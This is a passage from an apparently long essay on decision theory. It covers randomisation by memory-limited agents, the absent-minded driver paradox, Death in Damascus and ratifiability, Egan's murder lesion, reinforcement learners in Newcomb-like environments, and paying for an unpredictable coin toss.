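A restaurant owner wants to know how many different customers came in over a year but can't keep a list. The owner can pick at random a function that assigns each customer a fixed number between 0 and 1, remember only the smallest number seen, and estimate the count as 1 divided by that number. With 999 different customers, the smallest number averages 1/1000, and repeat visits don't change it. No deterministic method with so little memory gives a good estimate for every possible stream of customers. But the owner randomises only once, when picking the function, so the averaging argument still applies. If the owner has probabilities for the possible streams, some fixed function does at least as well on average. Randomising protects the owner against the worst case, whereas it improves the stop-sign driver's average result.

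Animals may also randomise when a deterministic plan would take too much memory. Icard describes a 1993 experiment by Machado in which pigeons pecked a left or a right key. They earned more food the more evenly their pecks covered all possible sequences of a given length. For sequences of one peck, alternating between the keys is perfect, and pigeons routinely learned to do it. For sequences of two, they learned left-left-right-right with slightly more difficulty. For sequences of three, the shortest perfect cycle has eight pecks (LLLRLRRR), and no pigeon found it. Almost all of them ended up pecking in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from coin tossing. The cycle is also hard to discover, so the experiment doesn't show that memory was the only obstacle.

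### The absent-minded driver's plan

The best-known problem of this kind comes from the economists Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). Someone sits in a bar at night, planning the drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. A driver who takes neither ends up at a motel, worth 1. The driver can't tell the exits apart and, on reaching one, can't remember whether they have already passed another.

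A deterministic driver either always exits and gets 0 or always continues and gets 1. Let p be the probability of continuing at each exit. The driver gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the plan is worth 4/3. Even a fair coin is worth 1.25, which beats both deterministic plans.

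In game theory, an agent has perfect recall if it never forgets what it has known or done. Piccione and Rubinstein use "absentmindedness" for a particular failure of recall, in which an agent can pass through two decision points on the same trip without being able to tell them apart. They prove, following Isbell (1957), that fresh coin tosses can be strictly better than every deterministic plan only if the agent is absentminded. Otherwise, the agent passes each distinguishable decision point at most once per trip, so its expected payoff is linear in the probabilities it uses there, and it can move all the probability to the best action without loss. With absentmindedness, the same probability can enter the payoff twice, as in p(1 − p). To get home, the driver must take different actions at two exits that look the same, which no deterministic plan can do. The stop-sign driver and the two-state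 guesser are absentminded in this sense too.

In Isbell's interpretation, the forgetful decision maker is an organisation that has to give the same simple instructions to many agents who act at different times, so the forgetting need not come from a faulty brain.

### What the driver should think at an exit

The driver sets off with the plan p = 2/3 and reaches an exit. Which one is it? The answer depends on the driver's self-model. In 300 trips, a driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the first exit 300 times and the second 200 times, so 60% of all arrivals are at the first. In general, the probability of being at the first exit is

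α = 1/(1 + p),

where p is the predicted chance of continuing.

Suppose the driver now reconsiders the whole plan and looks for a new probability q of continuing, to use at this exit and at any later one. At the first exit, the new plan is worth 4q − 3q². At the second, it is worth 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q. The driver therefore maximises

0.6 × (4q − 3q²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3q).

The best q is 1/3, with an expected payoff of 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to 2/3. The driver seems to have a reason to abandon the best plan, although they have learned nothing unexpected and their preferences haven't changed. But a driver who always continued with probability 1/3 would average only 1 per trip.

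The new plan also makes the belief it was based on false. If the driver continues with probability 1/3, then α is 3/4 instead of 0.6, and the best q becomes 1/2. The belief and the plan are consistent only when the driver continues with probability 4/9, which gives an average payoff of about 1.19 per trip.

Suppose the driver chooses only what to do at the current exit, and uses the self-model to predict the behaviour at the other exit. Exiting is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The two acts are worth the same, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

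For any p, exiting is worth 4p/(1 + p) and continuing is worth (4 − 2p)/(1 + p). The value of continuing minus the value of exiting is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), which is the slope of V(p) divided by the average number of exits the driver reaches. The two actions tie at p = 2/3 because the slope is zero there. If a small change in p can't improve the plan, a change at a single exit can't either. A driver who expects to continue more than 2/3 of the time would rather exit, and one who expects to continue less often would rather continue.

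| Rule followed at every exit | Chance of continuing | Average per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Revise the whole plan once | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Revise the whole plan until it agrees with the belief | 0.44 | 1.19 |
| Always continue | 1 | 1.00 |
| Proportional rule with an accurate self-model | 0.56 | 1.30 |
| Softmax rule, β = 1, with an accurate self-model | 0.58 | 1.31 |

The tie is a problem for a maximiser because, at the exit, continuing with probability 2/3 is no better than always continuing. A maximiser who breaks every tie the same way gets 0 or 1 per trip and has a false self-model. The sampling rules avoid this problem. A proportional sampler who forecasts its own behaviour correctly continues 56% of the time, and a softmax sampler with β = 10 continues about 65% of the time, close to the best plan's 2/3. Both do better than any deterministic driver.

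### The paradox and the replies to it

Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between two principles. One is that an agent with a good plan should keep to it unless its information or preferences change. The other is that an agent should always maximise expected utility given its current beliefs. They think the conflict is sharpest when the driver cannot toss a coin. The driver plans to continue at every exit, because that is worth 1. On reaching an exit, the driver thinks it is equally likely to be either one, so exiting seems worth 2. But a driver who would exit here would also have exited earlier, so this must be the first exit, which makes continuing best after all and starts the reasoning again.

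*Games and Economic Behavior* published Piccione and Rubinstein's paper together with several replies. In one reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) accept that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road but deny that there is a paradox. They argue that the driver controls only the action at the present exit and knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other. This leads to the calculation in which both acts are worth 1.6. Piccione and Rubinstein had included the same approach in their paper, after discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson, and had proved that the best plan always passes this test. Worse plans can also pass, because changing one act at a time can miss an improvement that requires changing several.

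Gilboa's reply, *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, recommends describing the problem so that no agent ever meets two indistinguishable decision points on one path. The driver becomes two agents who are equally likely to act first, each taking the other's behaviour as given. In the equilibrium where they behave alike, they follow the best plan. But the game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, more than a single absent-minded driver can achieve. Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that anyone in the driver's position would think of themselves as two people.

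Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) answer their critics in a second paper, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*. They ask why a driver should treat a change of mind as a one-off when identical circumstances may come up again. They also describe a computer program that works out the best plan and prompts the driver at each exit to accept (Y) or reject (N) it. If the driver types N, a new program takes over and continues with some fixed probability from then on. If that probability is 1/3, a driver who assumes they typed Y at any earlier exit values typing N at 1.8 and typing Y at 1.6.

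This gives the driver control over later exits, so it avoids the objection that the driver controls only the present one. But a driver who follows the advice will type N at the first exit and average 1 per trip. The calculation is wrong because it assumes that the driver kept to the old plan in the past while following different advice now. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the best original plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they question how an agent who reasons afresh at each exit could arrive at it.

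### Beliefs about where one is, and later work

The value of 1.6 at an exit is itself odd. In the bar, the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but at the first exit they would refuse it, even though they were certain to get there. Grove and Halpern, in another of the replies, call this the expectation paradox.

The number rises because a trip that reaches both exits counts twice in an average over arrivals. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) observe that absent-mindedness can change probabilities even when no new information arrives. In their example, a car leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits, so at the start the chance that it will take the first exit is 1/2. A passenger who finds the car at an exit, and can't tell which, gives the first exit a probability of 2/3, so the chance that the car takes the first exit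 falls to 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein also consider beliefs formed by dividing the probability of each complete trip equally among the exits the driver reaches on it. Under the plan p = 2/3, the driver then believes he is at the first exit with probability 2/3 instead of 0.6. Continuing now has an expected payoff of 1.67, compared with 1.33 for exiting, so the best plan no longer passes the test of choosing one act at a time.

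This way of forming beliefs can also lose the driver money. Suppose a driver who never exits is equally likely to be on a road with one exit or a road with two. At each exit, someone offers a bet that pays $1.10 on the one-exit road and loses $1 on the other. Dividing by trips, the driver gives the one-exit road a probability of 1/2 and accepts at every exit. Over the trip, the driver gains $1.10 or loses $2 with equal probability, an average loss of 45 cents. A driver who counts arrivals gives the one-exit road a probability of 1/3 and refuses the bet. Even so, Piccione and Rubinstein have no firm view about which beliefs are right.

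Later work has tested how far the agreement between plan and action extends. In the standard model, the driver's decision points fall into separate groups, and the driver always knows which group the current point is in. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* drops this assumption and finds a case in which the best plan fails when each act is evaluated separately. An agent with more information can also do worse than one with less. *Absentmindedness and persistent instability* describes an interpretation of the driver's problem in which, whatever the driver chooses, another choice then looks better, even if the driver can choose at random.

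Another proposal does without the probability of being at the first exit. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a LessWrong post with the same title as the economists' reply, Wei Dai (2009) asks why the driver shouldn't simply recompute the best plan at each exit and carry it out. This is the advice of updateless decision theory, on which an agent chooses the policy that looks best from the start instead of re-evaluating its options as it goes. It gives the right answer with less work, but Dai concedes that it is not very satisfying as an account of what the driver should believe, since it doesn't use those beliefs.

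Those beliefs easily lead to mistakes, as the comments on the post show. One commenter put α = 1/(1 + p) into the formula for the value at an exit and obtained (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at p = 0.53. The commenter recognised that this is the wrong quantity to maximise. It is an average per arrival and counts a trip's payoff twice if the driver reaches both exits. A plan with p = 0.53 earns only about 1.28 per trip.

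### Does thought always beat randomness?

A commenter on Dai's post also saw the driver as a counterexample to a view Yudkowsky had defended the year before. In *Worse Than Random* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that adding randomness can improve a method only if some step was doing worse than random. He argues that anyone who knows which step that is should be able to use that knowledge to design a better method without randomness.

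The essay's main example is a lock with 160,000 combinations. Entering 0-0-0-0 every time will almost certainly fail. Entering random combinations is much better, taking 160,000 attempts on average, but it sometimes repeats combinations that have already failed. Trying the combinations in order takes about 80,000 attempts on average and never more than 160,000.

Several commenters gave examples of useful noise. One described a motion detector that registers only objects that move at least 0.1 metres in a second. It would miss a chair moving at 0.09 metres per second, but adding a little random noise pushes the reading over the threshold about an eighth of the time, so the movement shows up over many seconds. The commenter added that shifting the readings by known, non-random amounts would work even better, which supports Yudkowsky's view.

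*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* considers a harder case, in which a program predicts yes or no by combining the advice of n experts. If the best expert makes m mistakes, the deterministic version makes at most 2.41 × (m + log₂ n) mistakes. The randomised version picks each answer with probability proportional to the weight of the experts behind it, and makes at most 1.39m + 2 ln n mistakes in expectation. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to the worst case in the proofs, which in effect lets an opponent foresee the deterministic answers but not the random draws. An opponent with a copy of the draws could defeat the randomised version too. Yudkowsky therefore expects the deterministic version to do better on ordinary problems, where nobody is trying to make the program fail.

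Yudkowsky allows two exceptions to the general rule. Randomness can help against an intelligent adversary, or when using everything one knows would take too much computation. The absent-minded driver fits neither exception, because there is no adversary and the driver can do all the necessary calculations in the bar.

A defender of Yudkowsky's view could say that the coin is a substitute for memory. Suppose the stop-sign driver carries a pack of 35 cards, three of them marked "skip", and throws one away at each sign. The driver then skips exactly three signs, at the optimal cost of 27.1, without remembering anything, because the remaining cards serve as the record. A pseudorandom number generator also has to store something that changes between draws, or it would produce the same number every time. A physical source such as radioactive decay needs no such record, however, and it would still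 lower the memoryless driver's cost from 28.1 to 27.4.

Yudkowsky's view has some support from computer science where memory is not the constraint. Icard reported in 2019 that most researchers in the field had come to believe that randomness does not enlarge the set of problems computers can solve in a feasible amount of time. Icard's claim about memory is compatible with this, because it concerns machines with a fixed number of states, while the computers in that theory may use more memory as their inputs grow. Jaynes held that more thought can always replace randomness. Icard replies that for some agents with a fixed memory, no amount of thought would help, and they can improve on randomising only by adding memory.

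## Death in Damascus: a choice that changes as the agent predicts it

The absent-minded driver needs a self-model to work out where they are. An agent may also need one because somebody has predicted its act and prepared for it. In Newcomb's problem, the causal theorist takes both boxes whatever they expect to do. But in 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a case in which the act that looks better depends on what the agent expects to do.

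A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo. In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death works from an appointment book, which he fills in weeks ahead using highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book names the city he will be in.

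Suppose the man knows all this before he chooses. Nothing he does now can change the book. But the more he leans towards Aleppo, the more likely the book is to list Aleppo, and the better Damascus looks. If he leans towards Damascus, Aleppo looks better.

### Why neither city is ratifiable

Say that the man would rather live on at home. Surviving in Damascus is worth 15 to him, surviving in Aleppo is worth 10, and dying is worth 0 in either city. Death predicts perfectly. Let p be the man's credence (his degree of belief) that he will stay in Damascus. Then p is also his probability that Death will be waiting there, and the causal expected utilities are

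staying: 15 × (1 − p)

fleeing: 10 × p.

In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) calls an act ratifiable if it has the highest causal expected utility supposing the agent has irrevocably chosen it. Neither staying nor fleeing is ratifiable here. Once the man is certain that he will stay, staying is worth 0 and fleeing is worth 10. Once he is certain that he will flee, fleeing is worth 0 and staying is worth 15.

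This happens only if Death is a fairly good predictor. If he is right with probability r, a man who is certain to stay values staying at 15(1 − r) and fleeing at 10r. Staying is therefore ratifiable if r is 0.6 or less.

Evidential decision theory avoids this problem because it evaluates each act on the assumption that the agent performs it. If Death is right 99% of the time, staying is worth 0.15 and fleeing 0.10, so the evidential theorist stays. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, considers a version in which survival is equally good in both cities but the journey has a cost. The evidential theorist stays in this version too, because the trip would not make survival more likely.

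### Deliberating until nothing moves

The causal theorist could go back and forth between the two cities forever. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a model of deliberation in which the agent changes its mind gradually. The agent computes the expected utility of each act from its current self-model, becomes somewhat more confident that it will perform the better act, updates its beliefs about the world to match, and computes again. Skyrms compares each act with the "status quo", the average of the acts' expected utilities, weighted by the agent's current credence that it will perform each one. A rule "seeks the good" if it raises the probability only of acts that are better than the status quo, and raises the total probability of all such acts.

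Suppose the man starts undecided, with p = 0.5, and at each step shifts his credence by two percentage points for every unit of difference between the two cities.

| Step | Credence in staying | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 7.50 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 6.75 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 0.575 | 6.38 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 0.588 | 6.19 | 5.88 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

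He stops when 10p = 15(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6. Both cities are then worth 6, so he has no reason to change his forecast. These philosophers call this fixed point of his deliberation an equilibrium.

If the man takes larger steps, shifting by eight points per unit instead of two, his credence alternates between 0.5 and 0.7 without end. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that in this problem deliberation that seeks the good cannot oscillate if it is continuous, and that discrete deliberation also settles if the agent's adjustments shrink suitably over time. One of Skyrms's rules multiplies each act's probability by the ratio of the act's expected utility to that of the status quo. With the numbers used here, this rule takes the man to 0.6 in one step from any starting point except complete certainty.

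Deliberation doesn't always lead to a ratifiable act, even when there is one. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent may take one of three boxes. The transparent box holds £100, and a demon has filled the red and green boxes according to its prediction:

| Box taken | Demon predicted red | Demon predicted green | Demon predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
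| Red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

Taking the transparent box is ratifiable, because an agent who is certain to take it values all three boxes at £100. But an agent who starts out thinking the three predictions equally likely values the red box at £103.33 and leans towards it, and this soon makes the green box attractive as well. Gradual deliberation ends with a credence of 2/3 in taking red and 1/3 in taking green, when the agent values both at £110. If the demon is never wrong, the agent actually gets £120 or £70.

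### A mixed act or a state of belief?

The man has now worked out that p = 0.6, but he still has to choose a city. He could let chance decide, as Harper (1986) recommended in *Mixed strategies and ratifiability in causal decision theory* for the original case, where the two cities are equally good. In that case, a 50–50 mixture of the cities is ratifiable, although neither city is ratifiable on its own.

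In the uneven case the mixture would be 60–40. Suppose Death can foresee the man's probabilities but not the result of the draw, and chooses his own city at random with the same probabilities. Then a man who has settled on 0.6 values each city, and every mixture of the two, at 6, so he has no reason to change his mind.

The man would do better on average with an even mixture than with this one. Death copies his probabilities, so the man's average utility is p × 15(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 10p = 25p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5.

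| How the man chooses | Chance of staying | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay, or always flee | 1 or 0 | 0 |
| Equilibrium of deliberation | 0.60 | 6.00 |
| Softmax rule, β = 1, with an accurate self-model | 0.59 | 6.06 |
| Proportional rule with an accurate self-model | 0.55 | 6.19 |
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 6.25 |

A man who plans to toss a fair coin will value staying at 7.5 and fleeing at 5, so a causal decision theorist would stay. But if he reasons this way, Death will have foreseen it. As in Newcomb's problem, the policy with the best average outcome is not ratifiable.

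The equilibrium probabilities also differ from those of the proportional rule, which gives an act a high probability because its expected utility is high. The equilibrium probabilities are the ones that make the expected utilities equal. At the equilibrium both cities are worth 6, so the proportional rule would give each a probability of 0.5 and move the man away from the equilibrium. The rule settles at a probability of 0.55 for staying, where staying is worth 6.74 and fleeing 5.51.

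The equilibrium of 0.6 coincidentally equals 15/(15 + 10), which is what the proportional rule gives when applied to the utilities of surviving. If dying at home were worth 5 instead of 0, the equilibrium would be 0.75, but the rule would still give 0.6.

A more basic objection is that people can't simply choose to act with given probabilities. Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, points out that hardly anyone has a suitable chance device at hand, let alone in "some convenient part of one's brain". Someone who did have one would face a different problem, with infinitely many options, one for each setting of the device. Armendt also warns against solving a decision problem by adding options to it. Paul Weirich had earlier imagined a Death who finds out if the man randomises and then hunts him down wherever he is.

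Arntzenius nevertheless keeps the term "mixed decision", but uses it to mean having particular credences about one's acts at the end of a rational deliberation. Arntzenius's deliberational causal decision theory requires these credences to be in equilibrium. Its motivation is a maxim named after the singer Édith Piaf, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. Arntzenius admits it is odd that such a theory evaluates a person's beliefs about what they will do rather than what they do.

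Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, also treats the equilibrium as a state of belief, but for a different reason. He compares an agent who acts too early with a blackjack player who asks for another card without first looking at the one lying face down. The player can work out a best move without looking, but it would be foolish to act on it when he can look without any penalty. Similarly, the man who starts at p = 0.5 finds that staying looks better. This is evidence of what he is likely to do, and so of where Death will be. He should take that evidence into account before he acts, and continue updating his beliefs in this way until he reaches the equilibrium. He may then pick either city.

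The credence of 0.6 is hard to interpret if the man is free to pick either act. If he always breaks ties in favour of home, he will certainly stay, so 0.6 would be a bad forecast. Joyce replies that at the equilibrium the probabilities measure how strongly the man's motives incline him to each act, and are no longer simple predictions. The man believes that people with his motives stay 60% of the time, but he need not believe this of himself.

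Joyce borrows this idea from the game theorist Robert Aumann, who interpreted the probabilities in one player's mixed strategy as the other player's beliefs about what the first player will do. Joyce says the analogy is imperfect because here there is no other player. Some philosophers, including Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, deny that a deliberating agent can have probabilities for its own acts.

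Armendt thinks that neither Arntzenius's requirement nor Joyce's is needed. Causal decision theory ranks the acts at every moment by the agent's current beliefs, and if deliberation has to stop, the agent should do what looks best then. This is plausible when thinking takes a lot of time or effort, and equilibria can be hard to compute. But all three accounts let an agent who recognises an unstable problem skip the computation and just pick an option, because the options will be tied at the equilibrium.

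### When Death foresees the final choice

In the original story, Death knows where the man will actually be, not just how likely he is to go there. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in this case mixed decisions fail even by the standards of causal decision theory.

Plommer illustrates the mistake with a bet on two pets, Tom and Tim, who are brothers and equally likely to be both cats or both dogs. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a bet that he is a dog. Now suppose you must bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog. This looks like an even mixture of two fair bets, but you are certain to lose. The value of a mixture equals the average of its parts only if what selects the part is independent of what determines its value. Plommer objects that Arntzenius values mixed decisions by averaging in this way, even though this independence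 is missing when Death foresees the final choice.

In the uneven Damascus case, suppose the man is sure that he will use the 60–40 mixture. He thinks that going to either city for certain would be worth 6. But he knows that Death has foreseen which city the mixture will send him to, so he expects to get 0 from it. He would therefore rather do anything else, so the mixture is not ratifiable. The same is true of every other mixture.

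Plommer concludes that rational choice can't require ratifiability, since no option is ratifiable in such cases. Plommer tentatively accepts Joyce's account of what the man should believe, and agrees that the man may pick either city, but rejects Joyce's claim that he may just as well randomise.

This does not entirely remove the instability, because if the man picks Aleppo and notices that he has done so, he will wish he had picked Damascus. Joyce accepts this and sees nothing irrational in it when every option leads to regret. The causal theorist calculates the value of 6 by asking what would happen if the man went to a city while the entry in the book stayed the same. But the man knows that he will in fact get 0, and he can't avoid this under any theory of choice unless he can get a coin that Death can't predict.

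### The murder lesion

The philosopher Andy Egan argued in 2007 that cases of this kind refute causal decision theory. In Joyce's version of Egan's best-known example, you have a gun aimed at a despot. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes them more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit.

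At first, you assign a probability of 0.2 to having the lesion, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. Causal decision theory seems to recommend shooting. But two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so if you learned that you were going to shoot, you would value shooting at about −16.7. Egan and the people he consulted found it clearly irrational to shoot and rational to refrain.

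Joyce and Armendt reply that Egan stops the deliberation too early. Only about 5% of those who refrain have the lesion, so once you are sure that you will refrain, shooting is worth about 7.9. Neither act is ratifiable. The two are tied when your probability of having the lesion is 1/4, and on Joyce's account you may then do either. Armendt adds that one would expect Egan's intuition from someone who has taken only one step of deliberation.

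Unlike in Damascus, the equilibrium here doesn't fix a single credence about the act. In his 2009 lecture, Joyce distinguishes two ways of updating. If you hold fixed how likely shooters and non-shooters are to have the lesion, you end up 32% confident that you will shoot. If you instead hold fixed how often people with and without the lesion shoot, your confidence is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 27.5%. Joyce prefers the second but has no decisive argument for it.

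In another defence, Bales (2020) argues in *Intentions and instability* that Egan's objection fails if the agent's options are intentions rather than acts. These replies show that causal decision theorists need not endorse shooting immediately, but they don't show that the intuition against shooting is mistaken. Someone who is sure that only refraining is rational will still disagree with these theorists.

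### Learners whose rewards depend on their policy

A program that learns by trial and error can face the same kind of problem without reasoning about itself. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose rewards depend both on the action they take and on their policy, meaning the probabilities with which they choose their actions. In the paper's example, other drivers cut in front of a self-driving car more often if it is known to be careful, so careful driving earns less reward as the car's regular policy than as an occasional experiment.

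The learners in the study estimate the value of each action from past rewards and then mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. An ε-greedy learner does this except for a small fraction ε of the time, when it tries another action. A softmax learner uses the softmax rule and gradually raises β, a process engineers call "cooling".

Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner explores enough for its estimates to become accurate, and its policy settles down, the final policy must be ratifiable. If the learner still took an action that was worse than another under that policy, it would eventually learn this from its estimates and change its behaviour. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent one holds 5. Under any given policy, taking both boxes gives 5 more than taking only the opaque one, so the learner can settle only on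 taking both. It then gets 5 each time, although a policy of always taking only the opaque box would give it 10.

They also proved that there is always at least one ratifiable policy if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy. But a learner may be unable to reach one. In their version of Death in Damascus, surviving gives a reward of 10 in either city, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the learner. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which gives an average reward of 5. An ε-greedy learner with a small ε can't do this because it always strongly favours one city. Once its estimates reflect that Death usually goes there too, it switches to the other.

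Such a learner might visit the two cities equally often over a long period, but this would not protect it, because Death responds to its current policy, not its long-run record. With ε = 0.01, it avoids Death only about 2% of the time and gets 0.2 on average.

Softmax learners can do better. Bell and colleagues tested them on an uneven version in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The only ratifiable policy is to choose Aleppo with probability 2/3, and it is also the best policy, with an average payoff of 6.67. In simulations, the learners reliably found this policy as long as their temperature fell slowly enough. They approach the point of indifference without any model of themselves.

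Slow cooling does not always make a learner settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose all three equally often, but any learner that comes close to this policy tends to move away from it. They proved that softmax learners almost surely never settle on any policy in this problem.

They suspect, but could not prove, that the same happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent copies the learner's probabilities. In simulations, ε-greedy learners kept switching from one move to another, staying with each for longer and longer. Settling into playing all three moves equally often would not have helped them, because that pays −3 on average, while a learner that nearly always plays the same move mostly draws and gets close to 0.

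These results apply to learners that assign values to single actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies. These learners settle on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. Such a learner would take one box in Newcomb's problem. If it could consider every mixture in the Damascus case with utilities of 15 and 10, it would toss a fair coin and average 6.25. These learners are harder to use in practice because there are many more policies than actions to try out.

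Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) follow up this idea in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*. They consider environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. They argue that an agent can do well across many such environments only by reflecting on its own behaviour, so its average score could measure this ability.

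Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a learner that doesn't assign probabilities to all of its hypotheses. Where it has no basis for a probability, it evaluates a policy by its worst result under any of the remaining hypotheses, much as the traveller who uses Γ-maximin does. It found the best policy in Newcomb's problem and did better than the classical learners they compared it with. So far, the method works only for simple problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state. It could handle a single meeting with Death, but not a car journey through traffic, because the state changes along the way.

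## Buying a coin toss to escape a predictor

The man in Damascus needs a coin toss that Death cannot predict. In *Dicing with Death* (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed adds a merchant who will toss a fair coin for a small fee. If the man buys the toss, he goes to Aleppo on heads and stays in Damascus on tails. Death has foreseen whether he will buy it and, if he won't, which city he will choose, but can only guess how the coin will land.

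### Why a causal theorist keeps the fee

Say that survival is worth 10 in either city, dying is worth 0 and the merchant charges f. Let q be the man's probability that Death is waiting in Damascus. The causal expected utilities are

staying: 10 × (1 − q)

going to Aleppo: 10 × q

tossing the coin: 0.5 × 10 × (1 − q) + 0.5 × 10 × q − f = 5 − f.

The values of the two cities add up to 10, so the better one is worth at least 5. The toss is worth their average, 5, minus the fee. Whatever the man believes about Death, at least one city therefore beats the toss by at least the fee. Even a free toss could at most tie for best, and only at q = 0.5. This is the averaging argument again, with the coin independent of where Death is.

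The evidential theorist uses a different q for each act. If Death predicts unaided choices correctly 99% of the time, each city is worth 0.1. The toss is still worth 5 − f, because Death can foresee the purchase but not the result, so an evidential theorist would pay any fee below 4.9. About 50 in 100 people who buy the toss survive, compared with 1 in 100 who don't. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theory is false.

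In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) retell the story with a life worth $1,000 and a coin that costs $1. The causal theorist values buying the coin at $499 and going to the better city at $500 or more, so she turns the coin down. Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even committed causal theorists would do this if they were really in Damascus.

Buying the toss isn't ratifiable either. A man who is sure he will buy it thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so he could walk straight to Aleppo, have the same chance of survival and save the fee.

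### Is an undecided mind already a coin?

One reply is that the man has no need to buy the merchant's coin toss, because he can already choose at random. Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, shows that gradual deliberation ends with the man evenly divided between the two cities and certain that he won't buy the toss. Something other than his reasons must then settle where he goes. Harper wrote that such an agent has turned himself into a chance device, and Lu asks why anyone would pay for randomness that comes free. The man could also toss the coin he was going to pay with.

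This works only if Death can't foresee how the man will break the tie. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, goes through the possibilities. The average payoffs are:

| What Death can foresee | Causal theorist, who stays undecided | Evidential theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − f |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − f |
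| Both | 0 | 0 |

The causal theorist does better in the first two rows. The comparison is a little unfair, because an evidential theorist who could also use an unforeseeable tie-break would value that option at 5 and take it. The third row is Ahmed's case.

Schwarz denies that causal decision theory recommends indecision in that row. In Skyrms's model, the status quo (here, being undecided) is normally worth the average of the options' values, which would be 5. But a man who knows that Death has foreseen how he will break the tie is certain to die if he stays undecided, so indecision is worth 0 and every definite option looks better. Plommer made much the same objection to mixed decisions. Buying the toss is unstable too, so the theory endorses no act and no state of indecision.

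Schwarz calls this awkward but sees some sense in it. Suppose the man had to give up both his arms to toss the coin. If he is confident that he will toss it, he should think Death equally likely to be in either city, so he could go straight to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and keep his arms. Perhaps tossing seems rational only because people assume that one of the three options must be rational, and the other two clearly aren't. If the theory has to recommend something, Schwarz suggests comparing how good each unstable decision looks to someone who has made it. The decision to toss then ranks first, with a value of 5 − f.

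Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, sketches how a causal theorist could justify paying for the coin toss. If deliberation ends in a tie, the man is really choosing between two ways of breaking it, one that Death can foresee and one that Death can't. The second is less likely to send him to Death's city, so it is worth a dollar. Greene himself judges whole decision theories by how well their followers do, and by that standard a good theory recommends paying.

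### Lu's two goalkeepers

Lu defends the refusal to pay. He first doubts that anyone could coherently believe the story. Death might have fitted a statistical model to the man's past behaviour, but that behaviour includes no earlier meetings with Death. Or Death might have simulated the man's reasoning, but the reasoning ends in a tie, so the simulation would too. The second objection seems hasty, because if an unnoticed habit or a computer's pseudorandom number generator breaks the tie, a good enough simulation can also copy that.

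Lu then compares two penalty kicks. In the first, the goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties by watching the kicker's muscles and face until the last moment. The kicker has a gadget that picks a side at random at the instant of the kick. Using it leaves a small scar on the kicker's hand but raises the chance of scoring from about 1% to 50%. Causal decision theory recommends the gadget too, because the gadget makes the keeper's information useless.

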